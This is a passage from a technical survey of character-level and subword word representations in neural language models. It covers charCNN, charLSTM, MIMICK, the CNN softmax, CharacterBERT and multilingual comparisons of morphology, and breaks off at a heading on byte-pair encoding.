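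All the neighbours of "Noahshire" are places, and three of them don't end in "-shire", so the network has used more than the ending. It may also have used the capital letter. The neighbours of "phding" are all "-ing" forms, and this grouping helps with predicting the next word or choosing a grammatical label.

The lists show much less about meaning. An English reader would probably take "Noahshire" for a county, but its neighbours include two foreign cities and a German state. "Phding" presumably means working on a PhD, and none of its neighbours relates to studying. Both words also have unusually clear endings, so they cannot show how C2W handles an invented word without one.

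"John", like "richard" in the charCNN, has other first names as neighbours despite their different spellings. This is because the network was trained on sentences containing "John" but none containing the invented words.

### Order and distance

Ling and colleagues saw a weakness in convolutional networks. Each filter captures the order of letters within its window, but the network loses the order of the windows. For example, "abaca", a plant fibre, and the made-up word "acaba" contain the same single characters and the same neighbouring pairs, even with marks for the start and end of the word. A charCNN with filters of width 1 and 2 would therefore give them identical vectors. An LSTM can tell them apart because it reads the pairs in a different order for each word.

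Wider filters, such as those in Kim and colleagues' charCNN, would distinguish them too. The weakness therefore probably matters most in long words, where two pieces of evidence can be too far apart for any one filter to cover. Lample and colleagues also argued that LSTMs suit words better in principle, because convolutional networks detect patterns that can appear anywhere, such as a cat in a picture, whereas prefixes and suffixes have fixed places. The start and end marks in a charCNN's input partly make up for this.

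The charCNN and charLSTM perform about equally well. Godin and colleagues gave a charLSTM the same grammatical labelling task as their charCNN. The charLSTM was slightly more accurate in Finnish (95.1% against 94.8%) and Spanish (89.3% against 88.9%), while the charCNN was slightly more accurate in Swedish (90.1% against 89.5%). The two models relied on somewhat different letters. In the Swedish plural "kronor" (crowns, the currency), the charCNN relied most on the "o" and "r" of the ending "-or", while the charLSTM relied most on "k" from the stem and "r" from the suffix.

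The idea that each direction specialises in one end of the word has only partial support. In *Character Eyes*, Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein (2019) trained charLSTM taggers in 24 languages and divided 128 units between the two directions in different ways. Using all the units for forward reading raised average accuracy by 0.25 percentage points over an equal split, and by about a point in Turkish, which relies on suffixes. This fits Lample and colleagues' expectation, but forward reading also did best in Coptic, the only language in the set that mainly uses prefixes. One large LSTM also has more connections than two small ones, which may account for some of the gain.

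### MIMICK: learning to imitate a word table

C2W learns as part of a larger network, from running text or labelled sentences. Often, though, researchers already have a good table of word vectors but not the text behind it, and only need vectors for the words it lacks. Pinter, Guthrie and Eisenstein (2017), in *Mimicking Word Embeddings using Subword RNNs*, trained a charLSTM called MIMICK for this purpose. It reads the spelling of a word w from the table and computes a vector f(w), and training reduces the squared distance to the word's existing vector e_w:

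loss = ‖f(w) − e_w‖²

Each word in the table is one training example, and no sentences are needed. After training, MIMICK can compute a vector for any spelling. Pinter and colleagues applied it to Polyglot, a collection of tables that list 64 numbers for each of a language's 100,000 most frequent words. In at least half of the 23 languages they studied, these tables lacked 29% or more of the word types in the texts used for tagging.

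MIMICK's neighbours for out-of-vocabulary words resemble those from C2W. It places the misspelling "developiong" near "compromising" and "inflating", and "pesky" near other adjectives such as "horrid" and "ghastly". But it places "lawnmower" near occupations: "tradesman", "bookmaker", "postman" and "hairdresser". Pinter and colleagues concluded that MIMICK does not learn meaning well, which they had expected because it never sees words in context.

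They also tested MIMICK on RareWord, a set of 2,034 pairs of mostly uncommon English words that people had rated for similarity. The score is a rank correlation with these ratings, where 100 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Polyglot alone scored 8.7, because it lacked at least one word in more than half of the pairs. Using MIMICK's vectors for the missing words raised the score to 27.0. However, on the 862 pairs for which Polyglot had both words, it scored 40.8 and MIMICK only 17.9. MIMICK had trained on Polyglot's vectors for these words, so it lost much of their meaning even when it had a vector to copy.

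MIMICK was better suited to grammatical tasks. With all the available training data, using its vectors instead of Polyglot's UNK vector improved part-of-speech tagging in all 23 languages, for example from 92.6% to 95.2% in Russian and from 93.4% to 94.0% in English. A charLSTM trained directly on the tagging task did better still in 22 of them. But when Pinter and colleagues limited the labelled text to 5,000 words, MIMICK outperformed it in 12 of 22 languages, sometimes by very little. With so little labelled text, the tagger's own charLSTM has few spellings to learn from, while MIMICK has already trained on 100,000 words.

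Reading letters in order may not be the best way to imitate a word table. In *Generalizing Word Embeddings using Bag of Subwords*, Zhao, Mudgal and Liang (2018) used the same Polyglot vectors to train a simpler model, which averages the vectors of all substrings of three to six characters in a word. It scored 36 on RareWord, against 14 for MIMICK in their test. Even edit distance, which counts the letter changes needed to turn one word into another, scored 18. But the substring model takes up 238 megabytes, compared with 649 kilobytes for MIMICK. The extra room to store details of individual strings may explain much of the lead.

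## The One Billion Word experiments: reading unseen words and predicting them

A charCNN or charLSTM can replace the word table at a model's input, but the models of Kim and colleagues and of Ling and colleagues still predicted the next word from a fixed list. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues at Google used spelling at the output as well. They trained their models on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which has nearly a thousand times as much text as the Penn Treebank and a list of 793,471 words instead of 10,000.

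### One large model, three uses of spelling

The word-level model has two LSTM layers of 8,192 units, and each layer compresses its output to 1,024 numbers. The tables of input and output vectors each hold about 820 million of the model's 1.8 billion parameters.

Jozefowicz and colleagues replaced the input word embeddings with Kim and colleagues' charCNN, which cut the input parameters from 820 million to 72 million. They used 4,096 filters, up from Kim and colleagues' 1,100.

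"Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling" introduced the CNN softmax for the output. It gives each word w the usual score z_w = h · e_w, where h is the LSTM's output, but computes the word's output vector e_w from its letters, using a second charCNN with its own weights. The CNN softmax still needs a list of candidate words to score, but a user can add a word without training a new vector for it.

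A charLSTM at the output needs no list. It receives h and writes the next word one character at a time until it produces an end mark. The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its characters:

p(cat | h) = p(c | h) × p(a | c, h) × p(t | ca, h) × p(end | cat, h)

These are the results on the benchmark's test text:

| Input | Output | Perplexity | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
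| Word table | Word table | 30.6 | 1.8 billion |
| charCNN | Word table | 30.0 | 1.04 billion |
| charCNN | CNN softmax | 39.8 | 0.29 billion |
| charCNN | CNN softmax with a correction for each word | 35.8 | 0.39 billion |
| charCNN | charLSTM | 47.9 | 0.23 billion |

At the input, reading words from their spelling cut about 750 million parameters and slightly lowered perplexity. The perplexity gain is too small to conclude much from, and it depends on the word table used for comparison. In *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, Baevski and Auli (2018) trained transformers on the same benchmark and reached a perplexity of 25.9 with a charCNN at the input. A word table that gives rare words shorter vectors reached 25.2, and training took 55 hours instead of 79. In a smaller comparison, the charCNN did better than this kind of table only on very rare words. Letting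 the charCNN read OOV words in their original spelling, instead of as UNK, improved perplexity by only 0.16, presumably because such words make up little of the text.

### Why spelling costs more at the output

Replacing the output table with a charCNN raised perplexity from 30.0 to 39.8. Jozefowicz and colleagues explain that a charCNN is a smooth function of spelling, so words that are spelled alike get similar vectors even if their meanings are very different. Training can't easily separate these vectors, because a change that raises one word's score also raises the scores of similarly spelled words.

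Similar vectors do less harm at the input than at the output. If "martial" and "marital" enter the model with nearly the same vector, the LSTM still has the preceding words in its memory, and its layers can magnify a small difference. At the output, there are no more layers to do this. The scores of two words a and b differ by h · (e_a − e_b), so if the vectors are nearly the same, the scores usually are too, whatever the context.

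The remedy was to give each word a short learned vector, corr_w, in addition to its spelling:

z_w = h · CNN(spelling of w) + h · (M corr_w)

The correction has 128 numbers, and the matrix M, which all words share, expands it to 1,024. A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that the charCNN gives "martial" the vector (1, 1) and "marital" the vector (0.9, 1.1), and that their expanded corrections are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Let h be (3, 1) after "The army imposed" and (1, 3) after "The form asks for your":

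| Context | "martial", spelling only | "marital", spelling only | "martial", corrected | "marital", corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The army imposed … | 4.0 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| The form asks for your … | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 |

With spelling alone, the right word is about 1.2 times (e^0.2) as probable as the wrong one. The corrections raise this ratio to about 67 (e^4.2).

In the real model, the corrections lowered perplexity to 35.8, which closes about 40% of the gap to the ordinary softmax. They also bring back a word table, at an eighth of the original width. It holds 128 numbers for each of 793,471 words, or about 100 million parameters. A word outside the list has no trained correction, so the model has to score it by spelling alone.

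Part of the loss may be due to how Jozefowicz and colleagues trained the CNN softmax. They first trained the LSTM with an ordinary output table, then froze it and trained only the new output layer, so the LSTM's output h had adapted to the word vectors in the old table. But Assylbekov and Takhanov (2018), in *Reusing Weights in Subword-aware Neural Language Models*, trained all the layers together and saw a similar loss. On the Penn Treebank, adding a second charCNN at the output raised the perplexity of their medium-sized model from 77.1 to 89.2. Using the same charCNN at both ends brought it back down to 79.9, with 30% fewer parameters than the original model, so the loss is largely avoidable on small texts.

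Using spelling at the output may even help with rare words. In *Character and Subword-Based Word Representation for Neural Language Modeling Prediction*, Labeau and Allauzen (2017) added character-based vectors to the learned output vectors of a Czech model, which improved its predictions. The predictions improved further when they removed rare words from the learned table and represented them by spelling alone. Unlike frequent words, rare words have too few examples to train good vectors of their own, so little is lost by removing those vectors.

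### Writing the next word letter by letter

The charLSTM's perplexity of 47.9 already includes an adjustment in its favour. A charLSTM can write any string, so it gives some probability to strings that are not on the list, while the other models divide all of theirs among listed words. To allow for this, Jozefowicz and colleagues computed the probability of every listed word at every position in the test text and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

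p′(w | h) = p(w | h) / Σ_v p(v | h)

This step, called marginalisation, takes an enormous amount of computation: about 127 billion word probabilities for a test text of 159,658 words. It lowered perplexity only from 49.0 to 47.9, which implies that about 2% of the charLSTM's probability had gone to unlisted strings. Most of the charLSTM's disadvantage therefore came from distributing probability poorly among real words.

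This was a small network attached to a frozen LSTM, and later results on the benchmark show that writing letter by letter can work much better. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2019) trained a transformer to predict text byte by byte (in English, a byte is usually one character). With 0.8 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 23.0, which matched good word-level models, whereas an earlier byte model with 0.2 billion parameters had reached 40.6. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports byte models that outperform subword models as size increases.

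The benchmark's scores don't measure whether a model can produce an unseen word, because Chelba and colleagues replaced all OOV words with UNK. Mielke and Eisner (2018), in *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere*, tested this on a version of WikiText-2 that keeps every spelling. They argue that a word's form is separate from its use. For example, "children" is an irregular plural, but it behaves in a sentence like any other plural. Their two-level model therefore predicts listed words as wholes. A second LSTM spells out a word only when the model predicts UNK, using the hidden state h, which indicates what kind of word fits.

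They measured bits per character, the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability per character. Lower is better, and this measure allows comparisons between models with different units:

| Occurrences of the word in training | Character model | Subword model | Two-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 4.01 | 4.00 |
| 1 to 99 | 2.08 | 1.70 | 1.64 |
| 100 or more | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

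The pure character model did worst on words from the training text, where it has to spell out even the most frequent words every time. It did slightly better than the other two models on unseen words, but all three did poorly, since four bits per character is as uncertain as choosing among 16 equally likely characters.

The spelling LSTM usually generates the right kind of word. Given the vector for "grounded", it generated "stipped", and given the vector for "Clive", it generated "Dickey". It has learned to add "-ed" to the first and a capital letter to the second, but it is still far from generating the specific word that a sentence needs.

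### The neighbours of "INCERDIBLE"

To show how the charCNN at the input handles OOV words, Jozefowicz and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of five strings. Two of the strings are misspellings, and the closest neighbour of each is the intended word, "INCREDIBLE" for "INCERDIBLE" and "TOWNHALL" for "TOWNHAL1". The other three are a web address, the number 7546 and the surname "Komarski". Their neighbours differ from them by only one or two characters, as "Konarski" does from "Komarski".

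Some neighbours are less useful because they resemble the word mainly in spelling. The second neighbour of "INCERDIBLE" is "NONEDIBLE", which shares only its ending with "INCREDIBLE". "Moodswing360" is listed as a neighbour of "TOWNHAL1", though the two have little in common except that both end in a digit. One neighbour of 7546 is 8566, which differs from it by more than a thousand.

Five examples can't show how often the network succeeds, and these five are easy. A program that counted letter changes would also match "INCERDIBLE" to "INCREDIBLE". None of the strings is a new word made of familiar parts, like "aridification". The list is evidence that the charCNN tolerates typing errors, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the network can interpret new words.

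### ELMo and CharacterBERT

The charCNN input was most widely used in ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models), which supplies word vectors to other programs. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) took the model with a perplexity of 30.0, halved its layer sizes to save computation, and added LSTMs that read the text backwards. The charCNN kept 2,048 filters and two highway layers. ELMo's average perplexity was worse, at 39.7, but its purpose was to represent text rather than generate it.

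For each word, ELMo computes a weighted sum of the charCNN's vector and the outputs of two LSTM layers, with the weights learned separately for each task. The result depends on the whole sentence, and ELMo can compute it for any spelling. Adding ELMo to a question-answering program raised its score from 81.1 to 85.8. That gain comes from the whole pre-trained model, including its use of context, so it doesn't measure the charCNN's contribution.

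CharacterBERT kept ELMo's charCNN but replaced the LSTMs with BERT's transformer. BERT's own vocabulary cuts "paracetamol" into "para", "ce", "tam" and "ol", and "choledocholithiasis" (stones in the bile duct) into seven pieces. El Boukkouri and colleagues trained BERT and CharacterBERT under the same conditions, first on general and then on medical text. These are the median scores over ten runs:

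| Medical task | BERT | CharacterBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying drug–drug interactions | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Classifying chemical–protein interactions | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| Finding problems, treatments and tests in clinical notes | 89.0 | 89.2 |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences | 85.0 | 84.8 |

The improvement is clear in the two interaction tasks and slight in the next two. The exception, sentence similarity, had only 600 training examples, and CharacterBERT's scores varied widely between runs.

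For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, El Boukkouri and colleagues also misspelled words at random by adding, removing, replacing or swapping letters. When they altered 40% of the words in the test text, CharacterBERT's lead grew from less than one point to about five. Training on misspelled text helped both models, but CharacterBERT stayed ahead.

In *Signal in Noise*, Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test than any list of neighbours, computing CharacterBERT vectors for 40,000 English words, 40,000 random strings and 20,000 invented but pronounceable words. A simple classifier could tell real words from random strings with 98.9% accuracy, and it classified 64% of the invented words, such as "flought", as real. CharacterBERT's vectors thus capture how word-like a string is, even for strings the model has probably never seen. Some of the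 separation may come from familiarity, since the real words were common, and the test does not show whether the vectors capture the right meaning.

### Why most later models chose subwords

CharacterBERT took 55 hours to train, compared with 26.5 for BERT. The charCNN is slower than looking up subwords in a table, but El Boukkouri and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the output. BERT learns by predicting hidden pieces of text, and it uses the same table of about 30,000 subwords for reading and predicting. CharacterBERT has no such table, so it needed a separate output list of the 100,000 most frequent words and was never trained to predict any others.

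A model can use the same short list of subwords for input and output, and can combine them to write words that are not on the list. Subwords also make training faster. In one of Baevski and Auli's comparisons on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a subword model trained in 35 hours and a charCNN model in 92. The subword model had slightly worse perplexity, at 27.1 against 26.3, and did poorly on rare words, but few developers would accept nearly three times the training time for that difference.

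Subword models also learn much of the spelling that a charCNN would provide. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) found that the embeddings of RoBERTa and GPT-2 contain enough information to spell up to a third of their vocabulary exactly. Giving a model spelling information at the start of training hardly changed how fast it learned, although Rabe and colleagues later obtained a modest gain by a different method. The charCNN has remained useful for analysing text in languages with many word forms. *Multi-Task Learning by using Contextualized Word Representations for Syntactic Parsing* (2026) describes training ELMo for such a language, partly to obtain vectors for OOV words.

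## Ten languages compared: which morphological patterns character models learn

Most developers chose subwords because they shorten training and simplify the output layer. The first studies of the charCNN and charLSTM could not show which kind of input captures more of a language's word formation, because each used its own texts and settings. Vania and Lopez therefore rebuilt the main designs in one program and trained them on ten languages.

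### One language model, nine kinds of input

The language model is always the same: two LSTM layers of 200 units and a softmax over the 5,000 most frequent words and UNK. Only the step that turns an input word into a vector changes. Apart from the word table, every version cuts the word into units, looks up a vector s_i for each unit and combines these vectors with a function f:

w = f(s_1, …, s_n)

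These are the units for "wants", again with ^ and $ as the start and end marks:

| Unit | "wants" |
|---|---|
| Character | ^, w, a, n, t, s, $ |
| Character trigram | ^wa, wan, ant, nts, ts$ |
| BPE piece | ^w, ants$ |
| Morfessor segment | ^want, s$ |

Character trigrams are overlapping strings of three neighbouring characters in a word. BPE builds its pieces by merging frequent pairs of neighbours, here with 10,000 merges. Morfessor is a program that learns from unlabelled text to divide words into likely morphemes. It finds the right boundary in "wants" but is far from reliable. *On Understanding Character-level Models for Representing Morphology* (Vania, 2020) cites scores for Morfessor's segmentations of 0.75 in English, 0.43 in Turkish and 0.34 in Arabic, where 1 is perfect.

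The function f is addition, a bidirectional LSTM, or the convolutional network of Kim and colleagues. Vania and Lopez did not use addition for single characters because it ignores order, and they used the convolutional network only for single characters. Together with the word table, this makes nine versions.

### Roots with gaps and words that repeat

Two of the languages, Arabic and Hebrew, have root-and-pattern morphology. A root usually consists of three consonants, and a pattern places vowels and other consonants around and between them. The Arabic root k-t-b, which has to do with writing, produces "katab" (wrote), "kattab" (caused to write) and "takaatab" (wrote to each other). BPE and Morfessor cannot isolate such a root because they only produce unbroken strings. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (Antall and Saha, 2026) describes the same limit for Tagalog,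 where "-um-" splits "sulat" (write) to give "sumulat" (wrote).

Indonesian and Malay use reduplication, which repeats all or part of a word. In Indonesian, "anak" (child) becomes "anak-anak" (children), and "buah" (fruit) becomes "buah-buahan" (various fruits). Vania also lists "kemerah-merahan" (reddish), from "merah" (red). Unlike a plural "-s", reduplication has no fixed string, so a model has to detect that two parts of the word are the same, whatever they are.

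### Perplexity by language type

The training texts had about 1.2 million tokens in most languages. The table gives the perplexities for the word table, the charCNN and the four versions that combine their units with an LSTM:

| Type | Language | Word table | Characters, LSTM | charCNN | Trigrams, LSTM | BPE, LSTM | Morfessor, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusional | Czech | 41.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 36.9 |
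| Fusional | English | 46.4 | 43.5 | 44.7 | 43.0 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Fusional | Russian | 34.9 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 27.7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Agglutinative | Finnish | 24.2 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 18.6 | 19.1 | 22.5 |
| Agglutinative | Japanese | 98.1 | 98.1 | 91.6 | 101.1 | 96.8 | 99.2 |
| Agglutinative | Turkish | 67.0 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| Root and pattern | Arabic | 48.2 | 42.0 | 43.2 | 39.9 | 42.8 | 45.5 |
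| Root and pattern | Hebrew | 38.2 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.3 |
| Reduplication | Indonesian | 46.1 | 45.5 | 46.6 | 46.0 | 43.4 | 44.9 |
| Reduplication | Malay | 54.7 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 52.5 |

Trigrams with an LSTM, a combination Vania and Lopez believed nobody had tested before, did best in six of the ten languages. BPE was close behind in several of them, and with an LSTM it beat Morfessor in all ten, even though Morfessor is designed to find morphemes.

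Addition did well only in Turkish, where added trigrams had a perplexity of 50.1, the lowest of all nine versions. Vania and Lopez suspect that Turkish morphemes are short enough for trigrams to match them well. In every other language except English, added trigrams did worse than the word table.

The best version improved on the word table by 17% to 25% in Czech, Russian, Finnish, Turkish, Arabic and Hebrew, but only by 6% to 8% in English, Indonesian, Malay and Japanese. The first three of these have less inflection, and a Japanese character can stand for a syllable or a whole word, so a character model has less to learn from inside words.

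The good results in Arabic and Hebrew are weak evidence that these models can handle root-and-pattern morphology. The texts leave out most vowels, as is usual in both languages, so "maktab", another word from k-t-b, appears as "mktb", where the root is an ordinary trigram. But Arabic writing does include long vowels, which can still split a root, as in "maktuub" (written). *Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization* (Gazit, Shmidman and colleagues, 2025) proposes rearranging the letters of each word before tokenisation, so that ordinary subword methods can find meaningful unbroken pieces.

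A large language model can apply root-and-pattern rules to new words even when its tokeniser mostly doesn't cut at morpheme boundaries. In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) had seven language models combine 20 invented Arabic roots with five patterns each. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-4, both since superseded, got 97% and 92% of the words right, and the other five got between 10% and 52%. GPT-4's tokeniser cuts Arabic words into about four pieces on average, mostly not at morpheme boundaries. Fanar, the only one of the seven with a tokeniser designed around morphemes, reached 52%. The models also differ in size, training text and ability to follow instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tokeniser.

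### A comparison with the correct analysis

Beating a word table shows that a character model has learned something about morphology, but not how much it has missed. Vania and Lopez therefore trained an "oracle", a version of the same language model that receives the correct analysis of each input word from human annotators. Its units are the word's dictionary form and its grammatical features. For "wants", these would be "want", verb, third person, singular and present. Annotations were available only for Czech and Russian:

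| Input | Czech | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Word table | 41.46 | 34.93 |
| Character trigrams, LSTM | 33.59 | 27.72 |
| Human analysis, LSTM | 30.07 | 26.44 |
| Human analysis, addition | 51.80 | 41.82 |

When an LSTM combined the morphological analyses, the oracle's perplexity was about 10% lower than that of the best character-based model in Czech and 5% lower in Russian. Combining the same analyses by addition gave worse results than the word table, so correct features help little if the network combines them poorly. In Arabic, features from an automatic analyser gave a perplexity of 42.9, worse than the 39.9 for trigrams. In an earlier evaluation, that analyser had assigned the full set of features correctly to 84% of words.

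The oracle uses information that spelling alone cannot provide. Many Czech and Russian word forms are ambiguous, and an annotator can use the whole sentence to choose the right analysis, including words the language model has not yet reached. Some of the gap may therefore reflect this missing information rather than the character models' failure to learn rules of word formation.

Annotation is expensive and raw text is cheap, so Vania and Lopez also tested whether more text could close the gap. They trained three Czech models on one to ten million tokens and measured perplexity on the development text, where the oracle had scored 28.8 after training on about one million:

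| Training tokens | Word table | Trigrams, LSTM | charCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 39.7 | 32.3 | 35.2 |
| 5 million | 35.2 | 34.8 | 37.0 |
| 10 million | 35.6 | 35.8 | 39.1 |

No model matched the oracle, but the test has a serious flaw. To keep the perplexities comparable, Vania and Lopez fixed the output vocabulary to the words in the original, smaller text. As they acknowledge, this puts models trained on more text at a disadvantage, because they may focus on other words during training. Both character-based models got worse with ten times as much text, which suggests a problem with the test more than a limit of character models.

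Stronger evidence comes from *Better Character Language Modeling Through Morphology* (2019), which describes character-level language models that also learn to predict morphological labels. The extra task improved their text predictions in all 24 languages studied, with larger gains for inflected forms than for uninflected ones. Adding more raw text did not reduce the benefit.

### Predictions after rare, frequent and repeated words

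Average perplexity can hide what happens with particular kinds of words. All nine versions learn their output vectors in the same way, and an LSTM depends most on recent input, so the choice of input should matter most for the word that comes next. Vania and Lopez therefore measured the perplexity of words that directly follow a noun or a verb. They called the noun or verb frequent if it occurred more than ten times in training and rare if it occurred fewer than ten times:

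| Preceding word | Word table | Trigrams, LSTM | BPE, LSTM | Human analysis, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech noun, frequent | 56.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 40.1 |
| Czech noun, rare | 73.0 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 42.6 |
| Russian verb, frequent | 47.7 | 39.1 | 47.8 | 39.8 |
| Russian verb, rare | 69.5 | 47.2 | 64.1 | 43.2 |

Character trigrams lowered perplexity by 15% after frequent Czech nouns and 23% after rare ones, and by 18% after frequent Russian verbs and 32% after rare ones. These differences are more direct evidence than overall perplexity that spelling helps most when a word has few training examples.

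The oracle did almost as well after rare Czech nouns as after frequent ones, presumably because labels such as "accusative" and "plural" are common even when the noun is rare. Trigrams did much worse than the oracle there, but after frequent Russian verbs they did slightly better than the oracle's human analysis.

BPE handles reduplication particularly badly. In Indonesian, it had the lowest perplexity overall, but after reduplicated words it had the highest of the three versions compared, at 117.2, against 101.7 for the word table and 99.2 for characters with an LSTM. Vania and Lopez found that BPE had divided only six of 252 reduplicated words correctly. It had often merged part of the repeated word with the hyphen or the start mark, so the two copies no longer consisted of the same units. Yet it had correctly learned eight of nine Indonesian prefixes and four of seven suffixes. Since reduplicated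 words make up only 2.6% of the tokens, its success with prefixes and suffixes probably affected the overall score more than this weakness did.

Producing reduplicated words is also harder with large pieces. Amrhein and Sennrich (2021), in *How Suitable Are Subword Segmentation Strategies for Translating Non-Concatenative Morphology?*, added artificial word-formation rules to German–English translation data. Under one rule, English doubled an adjective to express a modifier such as "not", as in "dangerousdangerous". These are the shares of test sentences in which a model produced a doubled word:

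| Units | Correct |
|---|---|
| BPE, 32,000 merges | 72% |
| BPE, 32,000 merges, cuts varied at random in training | 84% |
| BPE, 500 merges, cuts varied at random in training | 94% |
| Characters | 90% |

The models with 32,000 merges often joined two words of similar meaning, as in "mandatorycompulsory". They had apparently learned to write two adjectives with the right meaning, but not to copy the first one. This error disappeared with smaller units.

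Using small units was not enough when training examples were scarce. All four models scored 0% on words repeated three times in the German input, a pattern that occurred only 106 times in training. When Amrhein and Sennrich replaced the repetition with an explicit marker, accuracy rose to 99%, so the difficulty was recognising the repetition rather than translating it.

### Affixes without roots

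Vania and Lopez also listed the nearest neighbours of a few English words. "Man" is frequent, "unconditional" is rare, and "uploading" is out-of-vocabulary:

| Input | man | unconditional | uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word table | person, anyone, children, men | nazi, fairly, joints, supreme | (no vector) |
| Trigrams, LSTM | mak, vill, cow, maga | unconstitutional, constitutional, unimolecular, medicinal | drifted, affected, conflicted, convicted |
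| Characters, LSTM | mayr, many, mary, may | undamaged, unmyelinated, unconditionally, uncoordinated | musagète, mutualism, mutualists, meursault |
| charCNN | mtn, mann, jan, nun | unconventional, unintentional, unconstitutional, untraditional | unloading, loading, upgrading, upholding |

For "man", the word table clearly gives the best neighbours. For "unconditional", the word table's neighbours are useless, while the charCNN's are all adjectives with "un-" and "-al". Vania and Lopez conclude that models built from characters or word pieces learn what affixes signal, especially the word's class, but lose the meaning of roots. This would explain why these models can predict text better than a word table but give worse neighbours for common words.

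The lists only partly fit this reading. The character LSTM's neighbours for "uploading" share neither its ending nor its meaning. Kim and colleagues' large charCNN placed "richard" near other first names, so a character model can learn the meaning of some frequent words. Vania and Lopez used the settings of the small charCNN, which may have had too little capacity to do this.

The nearest neighbours of reduplicated words suggest a similar loss. With BPE and an LSTM, the neighbours of the Indonesian word "berlembah-lembah" (have many valleys) include other words with the prefix "ber-", such as "berargumentasi" (argue), but not "lembah" (valley).

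### One form, several cases

The oracle showed that character models miss something. In *What do character-level models learn about morphology?* (2018), Vania, Grivas and Lopez used dependency parsing to find out what that was. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and labels the relation. In "Masha reads a letter", it should link "letter" to "reads" and label it as the object. The score is the percentage of words with both the right head and the right label.

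They compared parsers in twelve languages, changing only how each parser represented words. All of them also received correct part-of-speech labels. These are the results for seven of the languages:

| Language | Word table | charLSTM | Human analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 80.8 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| Turkish | 61.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| Czech | 89.3 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| German | 84.5 | 84.5 | 86.5 |
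| Russian | 90.1 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| English | 88.9 | 89.4 | 89.9 |
| Arabic | 70.9 | 72.1 | 72.7 |

The charLSTM did especially well on out-of-vocabulary (OOV) words in languages with many word forms. In Finnish, it improved on the word table by 17.5 points for OOV words and 6.8 points for other words. Trigrams did worse than the charLSTM in all twelve languages, although they were the best input for language modelling.

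Human analysis still added 2.0 points in German and 1.4 in Czech, but only 0.4 in Finnish. Vania and colleagues traced much of this difference to case syncretism, in which one form of a word serves several grammatical cases. The German noun "Kraft" (power) has the same form in all four singular cases. The Russian "pis'mo" (letter) is spelled the same way as the object in "Maša čitaet pis'mo" (Masha reads a letter) and as the subject in "Na stole ležit pis'mo" (There's a letter on the table), so a network cannot tell its case from the spelling alone.

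The errors fit this explanation. In the German sentence "Ein eigenes Gelände gibt es nicht" (roughly, "There is no separate site"), "Gelände" is the object, but the charLSTM parser labelled it as a subject. On the development text, human analysis raised accuracy for German nouns from 81.4% to 87.1% and for pronouns from 86.0% to 93.2%, while verbs gained only about one point. Vania and colleagues also found 21 German words where the parser confused direct and indirect objects, and knowing the case would probably have corrected 20 of them.

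They then trained a small classifier to predict grammatical features from the parser's internal vectors. The table shows its accuracy for case, first from the charLSTM's vector for the word alone and then from the vector after an LSTM had read the whole sentence. The baseline picks the most frequent label that each word had in training:

| Language | Baseline | Word alone | Word in its sentence |
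|---|---|---|---|
| German | 35.2% | 35.7% | 80.8% |
| Czech | 71.1% | 74.4% | 86.5% |
| Russian | 71.6% | 80.5% | 90.4% |
| Finnish | 56.0% | 96.7% | 88.9% |

In Finnish, the spelling nearly always reveals the case. In German, it barely improves on the baseline, and the parser only partly succeeds in inferring the case from the rest of the sentence. The charLSTM was much more accurate on features that Czech spelling shows more clearly, predicting gender from the word alone with 98.1% accuracy and number with 94.7%.

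If case is the main thing missing, a parser should not need the other features. Vania and colleagues therefore added only a case label to the characters of each word:

| Language | Characters only | With predicted case | With correct case | Full human analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 90.6 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| German | 84.5 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.5 |
| Russian | 92.4 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.3 |

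Adding case alone closed nearly the whole gap, even when another program predicted the case labels. That program learned from the same sentences as the parser, but with case labels, so the benefit came from the added labels rather than more text. The German gain is less certain, because predicted case improved the development score by only 0.3 points.

Other researchers have not always found such gains. *82 Treebanks, 34 Models* (2018) reports that adding various morphological features, including case, to the input of an LSTM parser did not help, and found no explanation. *Enhancing deep neural networks with morphological information* (Klemen, Krsnik and Robnik-Šikonja, 2020) found that part-of-speech labels and morphological features helped LSTM parsers even when the features contained errors. Parsers built on BERT improved only with features that people had checked, and the gain was smaller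 when BERT had been trained for the particular language.

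## Byte-pair encoding: translating rare words in pieces

Vania and Lopez used byte-pair encoding (BPE) only to process input words, but a translation system also has to produce rare words. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted BPE from data compression in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) so that a translation system could process and produce almost any word with one fixed list of pieces.

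### What rare words consist of

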